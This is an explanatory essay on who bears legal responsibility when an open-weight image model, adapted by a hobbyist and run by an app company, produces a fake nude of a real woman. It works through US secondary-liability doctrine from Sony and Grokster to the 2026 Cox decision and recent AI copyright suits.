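# Responsibility for harm along the chain from base AI model to fine-tuner to deployer

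## The chain from base model to finished product

Liability along the AI value chain is the question of who answers for a harm when several parties contributed to the AI product that caused it. A typical product starts with a base model, a general-purpose AI model that others modify. One party trains it, another adapts it, a third distributes the adapted copy, and a fourth builds a service on it and finds customers. Courts and legislators have to decide which of them must compensate a victim and which should have taken precautions. The law they draw on is much older than AI. It developed to deal with dangerous goods and people who helped others do wrong, and it works best when the maker of a thing is easy to distinguish from its user.

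Open weights blur that line. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter without further help from the company that made it. People who alter these models may not know what data went into them. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

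### Six parties to one fake photograph

Suppose a company trains an image model, which turns written descriptions into pictures, and publishes the weights. A hobbyist downloads them and trains the model further on thirty photographs of a real woman, copied from her social media page. The hobbyist uploads the result to a model-sharing site. An app company downloads the file, runs it on its own servers and sells access by subscription. A customer types a sentence, gets a realistic nude picture of the woman, and sends it to her colleagues.

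The company is the base developer, the hobbyist is the fine-tuner, and the site is the host, like Hugging Face or Civitai. The app company is the deployer, and its customer is the user. The woman took no part in any of this. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call a person in her position the "recipient" of the AI's action. The meaning of "deployer" varies. In the EU's AI Act it covers the organisation that uses an AI system, while Reed and colleagues apply it to an intermediary who adapts a model for a particular purpose. More commonly, it means whoever runs a model in an app or service that people use, as the app company does.

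Real chains are messier than this one. The hobbyist might also run the app, or the user might skip the app and run the file on a home computer. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, points out that some hosts let visitors run models directly on the site and can monitor that use much as an app company can. In the example, a "generate" button next to the download link would make the host a deployer too.

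### Fine-tuning, LoRA files and merged models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to change what it does. Training a base model from scratch takes huge amounts of data and computing power, but the hobbyist starts from a model that can already draw faces, skin and fabric, so a few dozen pictures are enough to add one woman's appearance. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that the fine-tuner does not need to know how the developer built the original model, and the developer does not need to know how or why anyone will change it.

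Many hobbyists leave the base model unchanged and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adapts it to a style, subject or person. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. Instead of changing a table W, the fine-tuner trains two thin tables, B and A, and the adapted model computes with W plus their product, BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Two thin tables of width 16 hold about 131,000 between them, less than one per cent as many.

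A LoRA file is a set of changes to a base model and doesn't work without it. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on training language models in a classical Indian school of logic, describes the two usual ways of publishing the result. The fine-tuner can publish only the LoRA file, which users must load alongside a base model they get separately, or a standalone model with the changes already merged into its weights. The difference may matter legally because the standalone model is an altered copy of the base developer's work, while the LoRA file contains none of the developer's weights.

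People also merge whole models. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA* that nearly all the common methods amount to a weighted average, roughly α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the parent models' weights and the shares α add up to one. Merging requires no further training, so someone could combine a model that is good at generating nudes with a model of one woman's face in a few minutes. The product would have two or more fine-tuners behind it, none of whom had made a fake nude of her.

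### How many derivatives there are

Nobody has a full count of derivatives, the models people make by modifying other models, but the order of magnitude is clear. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face hosted over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. By late October 2026, the counter on its *Models* page showed 3,192,960.

The most popular parent is Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. Its August report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. The same report put the number of new Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day. By the start of December the total had passed 170,000, according to *Hugging Face报告* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Alibaba, however, told Fortune (2026) in August that Qwen had more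 than 300,000 derivatives. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions, since Hugging Face's March count also exceeded 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

Image models are modified at least as much. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that more models derive directly from FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, than from any other model. Civitai, the other well-known host, has mostly image models.

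These totals overstate the number of models that behave differently from their parents. Many derivatives are quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper machines. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 18 direct children in the data of Laufer and colleagues, and 13 were quantised copies. Other derivatives are made to remove restrictions, and some are very popular. In late October 2026 the trending list at Hugging Face included an outside account's version of Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image-2.1, which had "Uncensored" in its name and 2.18 million downloads.

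Tracing a derivative back to its source can be hard. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model but does not require it or check the answer, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models on the site name no parent. Their tool compares samples of two models' weights. In a test on 15 language models, it picked the right parent for all 13 that had one in its database, which suggests that a court could often establish ancestry even where the uploader did not disclose it. Someone determined to hide a model's origin can still defeat such methods. Licence terms also get lost. Derivatives tend to carry more permissive licences than their parents, and the conference version of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* adds that this often breaches the parent's terms. If the base developer's licence bans sexual images of real people, that ban may therefore be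 missing from the copy that the app company downloads.

### Who controls what, and who can see it

A company that keeps its model's weights private and lets people use the model only through its own servers has controls that it would lose by releasing the weights. It is both base developer and host, and often deployer too. Because every request passes through its servers, it can refuse some requests, keep records, close accounts, or quickly change the model for everyone. Partnership on AI notes that such models can still be misused, since customers can find prompts that get around the safeguards and in some cases can fine-tune the model through the company's service. When that happens, the company can use these controls to respond.

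Once the weights are published, the base developer loses those controls. If it learns about the fake nude in the example, it can take the weights off its own page, but copies already downloaded will keep working. It can release a safer version, but the app company can ignore it. Its influence over later harm comes mostly from what it did before release.

| Party | Controls | Sees |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Training data, built-in safeguards, licence, the decision to publish | Its own tests; little of what happens to the copies |
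| Fine-tuner | The photographs and the purpose of the extra training | The new data; usually neither the original training data nor the later users |
| Host | Listing, search, downloads, removal | Names, descriptions, sample images, download counts; not pictures that people make elsewhere |
| Deployer | Choice of model, filters, accounts, payment | Requests and finished pictures, if it chooses to look |
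| User | The request, and where the picture goes | Whom the picture shows; little about the model |
| The woman | Nothing until the harm is done | The picture, if it reaches her; often not who made it |

Reed and colleagues describe the same split in AI supply chains generally. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how the models will eventually be used. Intermediaries customise the models in the setting where harm occurs, but are often smaller and less skilled. Users know what they plan to do with a model but may not know its weaknesses. Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. That is persuasive when a bank's AI agent goes wrong by accident, which is closer to what they had in mind. It is weaker for the fake nude, because the user knew exactly what the app would produce and the app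 company could have found out by looking.

Fine-tuners are often amateurs. For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models for their own interest, including a hair designer and a physiotherapist. They generally supported rules against explicit harm, but they had no clear way to check whether a model was safe and were unsure how responsibility was divided between themselves and those before and after them in the chain. Many relied on their own judgement and feedback from their audience. Six released their models only in private Discord groups, so the files never passed through Hugging Face or Civitai. The true share who do this may well be lower, because the researchers recruited partly through Discord.

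### Direct and secondary liability

The law distinguishes direct liability, for one's own wrong, from secondary liability, for a wrong someone else committed. The user who made and sent the picture is directly liable. Depending on where the woman lives, her claim might rest on a statute against fake intimate images, on invasion of privacy or on defamation. The app company may also be directly liable, since its servers produced the picture. Secondary liability requires a wrong by one party and a reason to hold another party responsible for it, such as that the second party knowingly helped (contributory liability), encouraged the wrong (inducement), or profited from it while having the power to stop it (vicarious liability).

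Negligence, by contrast, is direct liability for carelessness, and the woman would have to prove four things. First, the defendant owed her a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. Second, it breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable person would have done. Third, the breach caused her harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened otherwise and the connection is not too remote. Fourth, she suffered a kind of damage that courts compensate.

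The base developer could contest every element of a negligence claim. Duty is the most disputed, because the developer has never dealt with the claimant and a stranger's deliberate act did the harm. Leaving pornography in the training data might be a breach, but she would need to show that a careful developer would have removed it. On causation, the developer will argue that the hobbyist could have used a competitor's model instead. Damage could also be difficult to establish, since courts have traditionally been wary of negligence claims for distress alone.

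Foreseeability matters at every stage of the chain. Wang and colleagues observe that it limits liability in most areas of law, which is why courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its maker cannot foresee most of them. Wang and colleagues still decline to excuse upstream developers, who are few, powerful and in control of what they release. The limit may also not protect these developers in the case of fake nudes, which anyone who publishes an image model today can easily foresee.

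The woman has practical reasons to pursue such a hard claim. The user may be anonymous, abroad, a teenager or broke. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when they are too poor or too hard to find for damages to matter, and the hobbyist may be judgment-proof too. Even if she wins against the user, the model of her face stays on the host's site and the next subscriber can make another picture. Undressing apps, which make fake nudes of real people from ordinary photographs, have already drawn lawsuits, and their operators can also be hard to find. The base developer and the host are usually companies with an address, assets and some power to prevent the next case.

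There are four competing views on who should have the duty of care. The first is that a developer who publishes a general-purpose model should be responsible for other people's misuse only if it intended that misuse. The second is that the base developer should have to take reasonable care over modifications it can foresee, including the hobbyist's. The third is that responsibility should follow control, and so fall on whoever modifies the model or puts it into service, here the hobbyist and the app company. The fourth is that the duty should fall on the host, because thousands of fine-tuners and deployers use a handful of sites that can refuse to host a file.

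## What contributory, inducement and vicarious liability require

Each of the four views must either fit rules that American courts developed for older technology or require changes to them. Most of those rules come from copyright law, because film studios and record companies were suing the makers of copying tools long before image models existed. Like the woman in the photograph, the studios and record companies had little to gain from suing the individual wrongdoers. But the toolmakers had copied nothing themselves, and their tools also had legitimate uses.

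### Sony: products with lawful uses

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, an early home video recorder. They argued that owners infringed copyright by taping films off the television, and that Sony contributed by selling them the machine. They asked for damages and an order to stop Sony making and selling it. Sony had not urged anyone to infringe, and its instruction booklet warned that recording copyrighted programmes might be illegal.

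In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Sony. Patent law already protected the seller of a "staple article of commerce", an ordinary product with a real lawful use, even when some buyers used it to infringe a patent. The majority gave the same protection to copying equipment, which needed only to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony's Betamax video recorder qualified mainly because of time-shifting, or taping a programme to watch it once, later. The majority held that this was lawful, and in the studios' survey 75.4% of owners used their machines this way at least half the time.

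The decision was close. According to Ochoa (2026), *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the justices first voted 5–4 for the studios, but Sandra Day O'Connor changed sides before the final opinion came out. Americans had bought about 800,000 video recorders by the trial and about 10 million by the time the case reached the Supreme Court.

The test depends on what a product can do rather than what most people do with it, so a tool with many dishonest users may still pass. The majority also relied on the fact that Sony had no contact with its customers after selling them a Betamax. This reasoning fits open weights well, because the developer likewise has no contact with users after they download the file.

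### Grokster: promoting the wrong

Two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, later relied on Sony's victory. They gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, with no central server. A statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one of the networks were copyrighted works, and the companies conceded that most downloads were infringing. They still won in the lower courts, because their software could also carry public-domain books and music that artists gave away, and because they did not know which files people were copying at any moment.

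All nine justices set that judgment aside in June 2005. Justice David Souter's opinion explained that Sony only stops courts from presuming an intent to infringe from the product itself, and that they may still consider other evidence of intent. Someone who distributes a tool "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that follow, however many lawful uses the tool has. This is called inducement. The Court had applied the same idea in 1911, when it held a film company liable for theatres' showings of its unauthorised *Ben Hur* because the company had advertised the film to them for that purpose.

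Souter pointed to three kinds of evidence against Grokster and StreamCast:

- **They pursued known infringers.** Both went after former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that copyright owners had already taken to court. StreamCast drafted an advertisement that called its program the "#1 alternative to Napster".
- **They made no attempt to filter.** Neither tried to keep copyrighted files off its network, and StreamCast blocked the internet addresses of people it suspected of monitoring.
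- **They earned more as infringement grew.** Both lived off advertising, which brought in more money the more people used the software, and most of that use was infringing.

In MGM v. Grokster, Justice Souter wrote that the defendants' advertising income would not prove unlawful intent by itself. He added in a footnote that a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses, because that would come too close to taking back the protection Sony had won.

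The inducement rule is fairly favorable to the developer of an image model. Publishing a model without a nudity filter is not inducement, although the omission can add weight to other evidence. That evidence need not be public. The Court used StreamCast's draft Napster advertisements against the company even though nobody established that they ever ran. A developer's internal messages about why people will want its model could therefore matter as much as its launch announcement.

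The justices did not settle how much lawful use a product needs to be protected. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues thought Grokster had offered little more than anecdotes about lawful file-sharing. Stephen Breyer and two others thought the evidence was enough, and would deny protection only to products that people use almost exclusively to infringe. Breyer also wrote that the lawful use must be plausible, not just theoretical. He would not protect a descrambler, a device for watching encoded broadcasts without paying, even if someone could imagine an honest use for it. This disagreement matters little for a general-purpose model but a good deal for a model trained to do one thing.

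### Cox: knowledge is not intent

Grokster did not overturn another theory of contributory infringement. Since 1971, federal appeals courts had also held people liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it, even without encouraging it. Those most exposed to this theory would have been hosts that leave a file up after a complaint and app companies that ignore what their customers make.

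Sony Music and other rights holders sued Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, for contributory copyright infringement. A monitoring firm had traced illegal music-sharing to particular connections and reported them to Cox. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* puts the total at no fewer than 163,148 notices over two years. Cox had a 13-step system of warnings and suspensions, but Ochoa points out that it closed only 32 accounts for repeat infringement in that period, while it closed hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

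A Virginia jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement and awarded $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious finding and ordered a new trial on damages. It upheld contributory liability because, in its view, supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe was enough.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, as Grokster and StreamCast did, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that customers will infringe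 is not enough. Cox had discouraged infringement by sending warnings and suspending accounts, and internet connections have many lawful uses.

The decision reaches well beyond internet providers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft backed Cox in a brief filed by Mayer Brown, according to the firm's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026). The Congressional Research Service expects that copyright owners will find it harder to hold AI companies liable for what users do (*Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

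Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. She argued that the Court's earlier cases had left room for other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting, and that the majority had ruled them out without a meaningful explanation. On her approach, a court may sometimes infer intent when someone acts knowing that a result is substantially certain. Cox was still not liable because it knew too little about who was infringing. Each notice identified only an internet connection, and the infringer might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served whole universities and hospitals.

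The company that runs an AI app, by contrast, can tie each request to a customer's account. Those records could prove intent under Sotomayor's test, but under Thomas's they would prove little unless the company had also encouraged unlawful requests or offered a service with no real lawful use.

Ochoa mainly criticizes Thomas for treating a service as if it were a product. Sony sold a recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it couldn't know which buyers would infringe. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can cut off one it learns is infringing. In the AI chain, the host and the app company have such a relationship, unlike a developer who has published weights, but after Cox this difference no longer affects contributory liability. Lower courts may resist that result. Ochoa reports that one has already distinguished Cox on grounds he considers weak,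 and he expects copyright owners to present specific knowledge as evidence of inducement.

### Vicarious liability: control and profit

Cox did not change vicarious liability, which does not depend on intent. A defendant is vicariously liable for copyright infringement, even without knowing about it, if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The owner of a music venue, for instance, can be liable when a band plays unlicensed songs, even if the owner did not know which songs the band would play. Courts developed the rule from an employer's responsibility for employees and gradually extended it to others with the power to stop a wrong.

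Two file-sharing cases from the Ninth Circuit appeals court show what control means. Napster kept a central index of the songs on its users' computers. It could search that index and bar users, so the court held in 2001 that it could be vicariously liable for failing to do so. Grokster and StreamCast designed their software to work without a central index. In 2004 the court found that they could neither monitor nor control how people used it, and rejected vicarious liability. The Supreme Court then decided Grokster on inducement.

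The vicarious liability claim in Cox failed because the record companies did not prove that Cox profited directly from infringement. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that subscribers paid a flat monthly fee, so Cox would have earned the same if they had all stopped infringing. The record companies argued that file-sharing made up 13% of Cox's traffic and that customers with many infringement notices against them paid more for heavier data use. The court answered that people also pay for fast connections to stream films or play games, and it found no evidence that the chance to infringe attracted customers to Cox or led them to pay more.

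Sony Music asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, and the Court declined on 30 June 2025, the same day it agreed to hear Cox's appeal on contributory liability. Declining the case did not endorse the flat-fee ruling, which binds federal courts only in Virginia and four nearby states. Judges elsewhere may take a broader view of profit. Ochoa predicts that copyright owners will now rely more on vicarious liability, perhaps against services funded by advertising. Most courts already treat the power to cut off a customer's access as control.

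### Aiding and abetting: the counterpart for injuries

Copyright rules do not automatically apply to a claim over a fake nude. Thomas's reasoning in Cox rested on the Copyright Act, which does not mention secondary liability, and on the parallel with patent law, where Congress has written the same two routes to such liability into the statute. Even trademark law has a looser test, under which a company has been liable since 1982 if it keeps supplying someone it has reason to know is infringing. Claims for invasion of privacy or defamation mostly come under state law, where the nearest counterpart to contributory liability is aiding and abetting. A negligence claim does not require intent.

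The Supreme Court's leading modern case on aiding and abetting is Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law that lets terrorism victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to the attackers. They alleged that the group used the platforms, recommendation algorithms spread its posts, and the companies did too little to remove them. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

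The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains the Court's reasoning. The help must relate to a particular wrongful act, here the Istanbul attack, and not just to the wrongdoer's general activities. Running a platform that is open to everyone is no more culpable than providing email or mobile phones, and the algorithms treated the group's posts like any others. The remaining complaint was that the companies had failed to act, and the Court required much stronger proof of assistance and knowledge for that claim.

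Thomas drew on a 1983 case described in the Reporters Committee's *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*. The family of a man killed by a burglar successfully sued the burglar's live-in partner, who had done the secretarial work and record-keeping for his criminal business. She had no part in the killing, but she was liable because she helped him continuously and worked closely with him. An app company that processes one request for fake nudes after another has a role closer to hers than Twitter's was, while a base developer's role is much further from hers.

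In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025) the Court applied the same idea to manufacturers. Mexico sued seven American gun makers over weapons that dealers had sold illegally to traffickers. A federal statute shields gun makers from most such suits, and Mexico tried to get past it by alleging that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the complaint did not plausibly allege aiding and abetting. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes her statement that a manufacturer is not "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" whose lawbreaking it fails to prevent. The journalist Amy Howe reported that Jackson added in a separate opinion that Mexico had not identified the dealers who broke the law.

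The woman in the example could have a stronger case than Mexico on that last point, because she has a particular picture and perhaps the name of the app that made it. She would still have to show that the base developer consciously took part in the wrong, and a developer that supplies thousands of strangers on the same terms looks a lot like a gun maker supplying independent dealers. Neither decision settles her case, because both interpret federal statutes and state courts can define aiding and abetting differently under their own law. Jackson similarly warned in Taamneh that its principles do not necessarily carry over to other contexts.

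### The doctrines applied to the fake nude

In the table, the copyright tests apply by analogy, with the fake nude in place of the infringing copy. They would apply directly only to a claim about copying, for example if the woman had taken the thirty photographs herself and sued over their use.

| Party | Inducement | Tailored to the wrong | Vicarious liability | Aiding and abetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
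| Base developer | Unlikely, unless its marketing or internal messages promote fake nudes. Weak filters are not enough alone. | No. The model can draw almost anything. | Unlikely. It cannot stop copies already downloaded, and a free download earns it nothing from the picture. | Unlikely. It knows nothing of the hobbyist, the customer or the woman. |
| Fine-tuner | Depends on the upload. Nude sample images or tips on making them would be strong evidence. | Possible, if sexual images of her are the file's only realistic use. | Unlikely. The hobbyist has no control after the upload and no share of the app's income. | Possible, if the hobbyist made the file for this purpose. |
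| Host | Unlikely for a neutral listing. Stronger if it promotes models for making fake nudes. | No, for a site with many kinds of model. | Uncertain. It can remove the file, but direct profit is hard to show. | Weak if it only failed to act. Stronger if it actively helped after learning about this file. |
| Deployer | Strong if it advertises undressing. | Likely for a dedicated undressing app, not for a general image app. | Strong if customers come for fake nudes. It controls the accounts and takes the money. | Strong if it knows what customers are making and keeps producing it. |
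| User | Not needed: directly liable. | Not needed. | Not needed. | Not needed. |

The app company is the easiest to hold liable, and a court might find it directly liable without using any of these doctrines. Its subscription model would not help it much, because people who subscribe to an undressing app are paying to commit the wrong. Cox's flat fee protected it because its customers wanted the internet for reasons other than infringement. A general image app with a few abusive customers would have a better defence, closer to Cox's.

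The hobbyist's liability depends heavily on what the file is for. A LoRA trained on ordinary photographs of the woman can also produce a portrait of her in a garden, which the hobbyist will call a substantial lawful use. Breyer's descrambler example suggests that this use is only theoretical if the file's name, sample images and history all indicate that it is for making nudes. This argument against the hobbyist is weaker when the abusive product is a merger of two models, because neither file alone is tailored to the abuse, although the combination may have no other purpose. The woman would have to look for evidence that one of the fine-tuners encouraged people to combine them.

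General-purpose weights pass the Sony test easily. A claimant might try to define the product more narrowly, as the model's ability to make realistic nudes of real people, and argue that this ability has no lawful use worth protecting. Cox makes that difficult, because Thomas considered the uses of internet access as a whole, not those of file-sharing alone. Even the "uncensored" version of Qwen-Image on Hugging Face's trending list would probably pass, since adults can lawfully make and look at erotic art. Its name is more useful to a claimant as evidence of inducement, but only against whoever chose the name.

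In most courts, the host's power to remove a file is enough to establish control, but the woman would also have to show that the site made money from this particular kind of model. In the United States, the host would also invoke Section 230, a federal law that stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The Supreme Court declined to interpret Section 230 in a companion case to Taamneh.

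Vicarious liability does not fit the base developer well because the developer cannot recall published weights. A licence that bans fake nudes gives it a legal right to object, but the test also requires the ability to supervise, and the developer usually does not know who is running the model. On much the same ground, the Ninth Circuit held that Grokster and StreamCast were not vicariously liable. As that case shows, a drawback of the rule is that a company can reduce its exposure by giving up control, when a victim would want it to keep control. The position changes for images that customers pay to generate on the developer's own servers, because the developer can close their accounts and, if it charges by the image, earns income from each one.

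## The view that upstream developers answer only for harm they intend

The view most favourable to base developers is that a company which publishes a general-purpose model should answer for other people's misuse only if it intended that misuse. Cox made that the law for contributory copyright infringement in the United States. Applied to AI in general, the view would also protect the developer from the woman's negligence claim, which does not depend on intent.

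### The case for an intent rule

Supporters of this view start with the benefits of open models. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, came out in August 2022. CompVis, a university research group in Munich, published the first version in collaboration with the AI company Runway, using computing power from the British company Stability AI. The High Court of Justice's judgment in a later lawsuit, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), quotes what the people involved said at the time. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, predicted that such models would "enable billions to be more creative, happy and communicative". An engineer at Hugging Face hoped to "help democratize ML capabilities with the whole community".

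The legal argument treats a model like a video recorder or an internet connection. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) reasons that a company offering a tool with substantial legitimate uses should not be liable just because some customers infringe with it, if the company did not market, design or steer the tool towards infringement. Stability made much the same argument when artists sued it in California. People can use Stable Diffusion to make pictures without naming an artist or imitating anyone's style.

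Supporters also argue that other people made the decisions that led to the harm. CompVis released the weights under a licence that banned certain harmful uses. On its download page, it described the weights as "research artifacts" and advised against building products on them without further safety measures. An app company that ignored this advice made its own choice, as did the hobbyist and the customer who sent the fake nude. The base developer knew nothing about any of them.

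The last argument is that liability for knowledge alone would end open release. A developer that publishes a popular image model knows that some of the people who download it will abuse it, but it doesn't know which ones and can't cut them off afterwards. If knowing about misuse were enough for liability, the developer would have to publish nothing to be safe. Only companies that keep their models on their own servers could carry on.

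That overstates what the old rule required. Before Cox, courts asked whether the defendant knew about infringement by particular people or of particular works, not whether it knew that some customers would inevitably infringe. A developer that never hears from its users would seldom have had such knowledge. The rule was a much bigger threat to hosts and app companies, which receive complaints and can act on them. An intent rule therefore adds more protection for them than for the base developer.

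### Copyright claims against AI companies since Cox

Claimants soon began to drop contributory claims, which seek to hold developers liable for infringement by their users. Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) describes a ruling that let news publishers sue Cohere, a developer of language models, over infringement by its users as well as its own copying. The publishers dropped their contributory claim in July 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspaper had dropped its claim in June, after OpenAI argued that it could not meet the new intent standard. Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reports that Midjourney, which runs an image generator, asked a Los Angeles court in July to reject the film studios' contributory claim,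 arguing that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* predicts that most of the remaining claims will also be eliminated. Some claimants may argue that a model is tailored to infringement, but the blog predicts they will lose because these models can also create non-infringing works.

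A withdrawn claim is weaker evidence than a judgment. Publishers can still sue an AI company for copying their articles to train its model, so they lose little by giving up a secondary claim. The woman in the photograph has no similar claim to fall back on against the base developer, which may never have held a picture of her.

Two rulings reached the opposite conclusion, both at an early stage when judges must assume that the claimant's allegations are true. In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, authors sued the chip maker over NeMo Megatron, its toolkit for building language models. They alleged that NVIDIA gave customers scripts that downloaded and prepared a training dataset called The Pile, and that the dataset included about 196,640 books from a pirate library. NVIDIA argued that its toolkit, like Cox's internet service, has many lawful uses. The authors replied that they were suing over the scripts,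 not the toolkit.

On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim continue. He accepted, for now, that the scripts might have no use except to fetch pirated books, which would make them tailored to infringement, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). He also accepted inducement as a separate route. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* reports that he rejected NVIDIA's argument that inducement requires advertising or promotion. He held that advertising is only one example of inducement and that writing and distributing the code could be enough. The plaintiffs had also alleged that NVIDIA knew more than what the product could do in general, since it had trained its own models on The Pile before distributing the scripts.

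The authors' vicarious liability claim failed, though Tigar allowed them to try again. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting the books elsewhere or that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

Claimants can't use Nazemian to separate a model's bad abilities from its good ones. The scripts in that case were separate files that did one job, while a model's ability to draw nudes is spread through the same weights that draw landscapes. But the case does make everything published alongside the weights worth examining, because a developer whose model is lawful could still be liable for a companion program that exists only to help people misuse it.

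The other ruling, Grecco v. Twitter, came on 31 March 2026, six days after Cox. A photographer's company alleged that it had sent Twitter, now X, more than 100 notices identifying pictures that users had posted without permission, and that Twitter had done nothing. The court let the company's contributory claim proceed. In a footnote, it distinguished Cox because the defendant in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit takes this to mean that Cox does not protect willful blindness to specific infringement.

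That reading is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's two routes to liability, because ignoring complaints fits neither unless a court treats silence as encouragement. Ochoa expected copyright owners to argue something like this, and Grecco shows that a trial court may accept it. If higher courts reject the argument, a host will be able to leave a reported file up without becoming a contributory infringer. Some claimants are not waiting for higher courts to decide. Mealey's *X, Music Publishers Dismiss Induced Infringement Claims In Wake Of Cox* (2026) reported that music publishers agreed in July to permanently end a similar case against X.

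### Andersen v. Stability AI: an inducement claim over published weights

The case closest to the base developer's position, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, began before *Cox*. A group of artists claimed that Stability and Runway had trained Stable Diffusion on their work and then induced infringement by giving the model away. Stability invoked *Grokster*, arguing that the artists had identified no active steps to encourage infringement and did not dispute that the model had substantial lawful uses. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the claim.

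Judge William Orrick relied partly on Mostaque's public statement that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that can "recreate" any of them, and on academic papers reporting that image models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. Most importantly, he relied on the artists' allegation that the model was built largely on copyrighted works and could not operate without drawing on them. If so, the case differed from the sale of video recorders, because infringement would result from the product's design rather than from a customer's misuse. Stability called any reproduction a glitch, and Orrick left that dispute for a later stage.

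Runway objected that the remarks were Stability's, not its own, but the claim against it went ahead. The artists alleged that Runway had helped train the model and so knew how it worked, had distributed the weights through popular coding websites, and sold products containing them.

Cox probably weakens the claim against Runway most, because that claim rests on knowledge plus distribution, which is close to what the Supreme Court found insufficient. Against Stability, the artists still have Mostaque's remark, but describing what a model can do is not the same as urging people to infringe with it. Their design argument must now fit one of the two routes that Thomas allowed. Nazemian may help the artists, since Tigar treated distributing code as possible inducement, but his reasoning concerned code with a single alleged purpose. The main test will probably come at summary judgment, when a judge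 decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. Orrick has moved that hearing from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

Even a win for the artists would do little for the woman. They say that every use of Stable Diffusion draws on their work, whatever the user types, but a model produces nudes of her only if somebody makes it do so.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI: whether the weights are a copy

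An intent rule protects a developer only from liability for other people's wrongs. If the weights contain unlawful copies, publishing them is the developer's own wrong, whatever users do with them. Orrick noted that this part of the artists' case depends on whether the model contains their works in some form. An English judge has decided that question for a different set of pictures.

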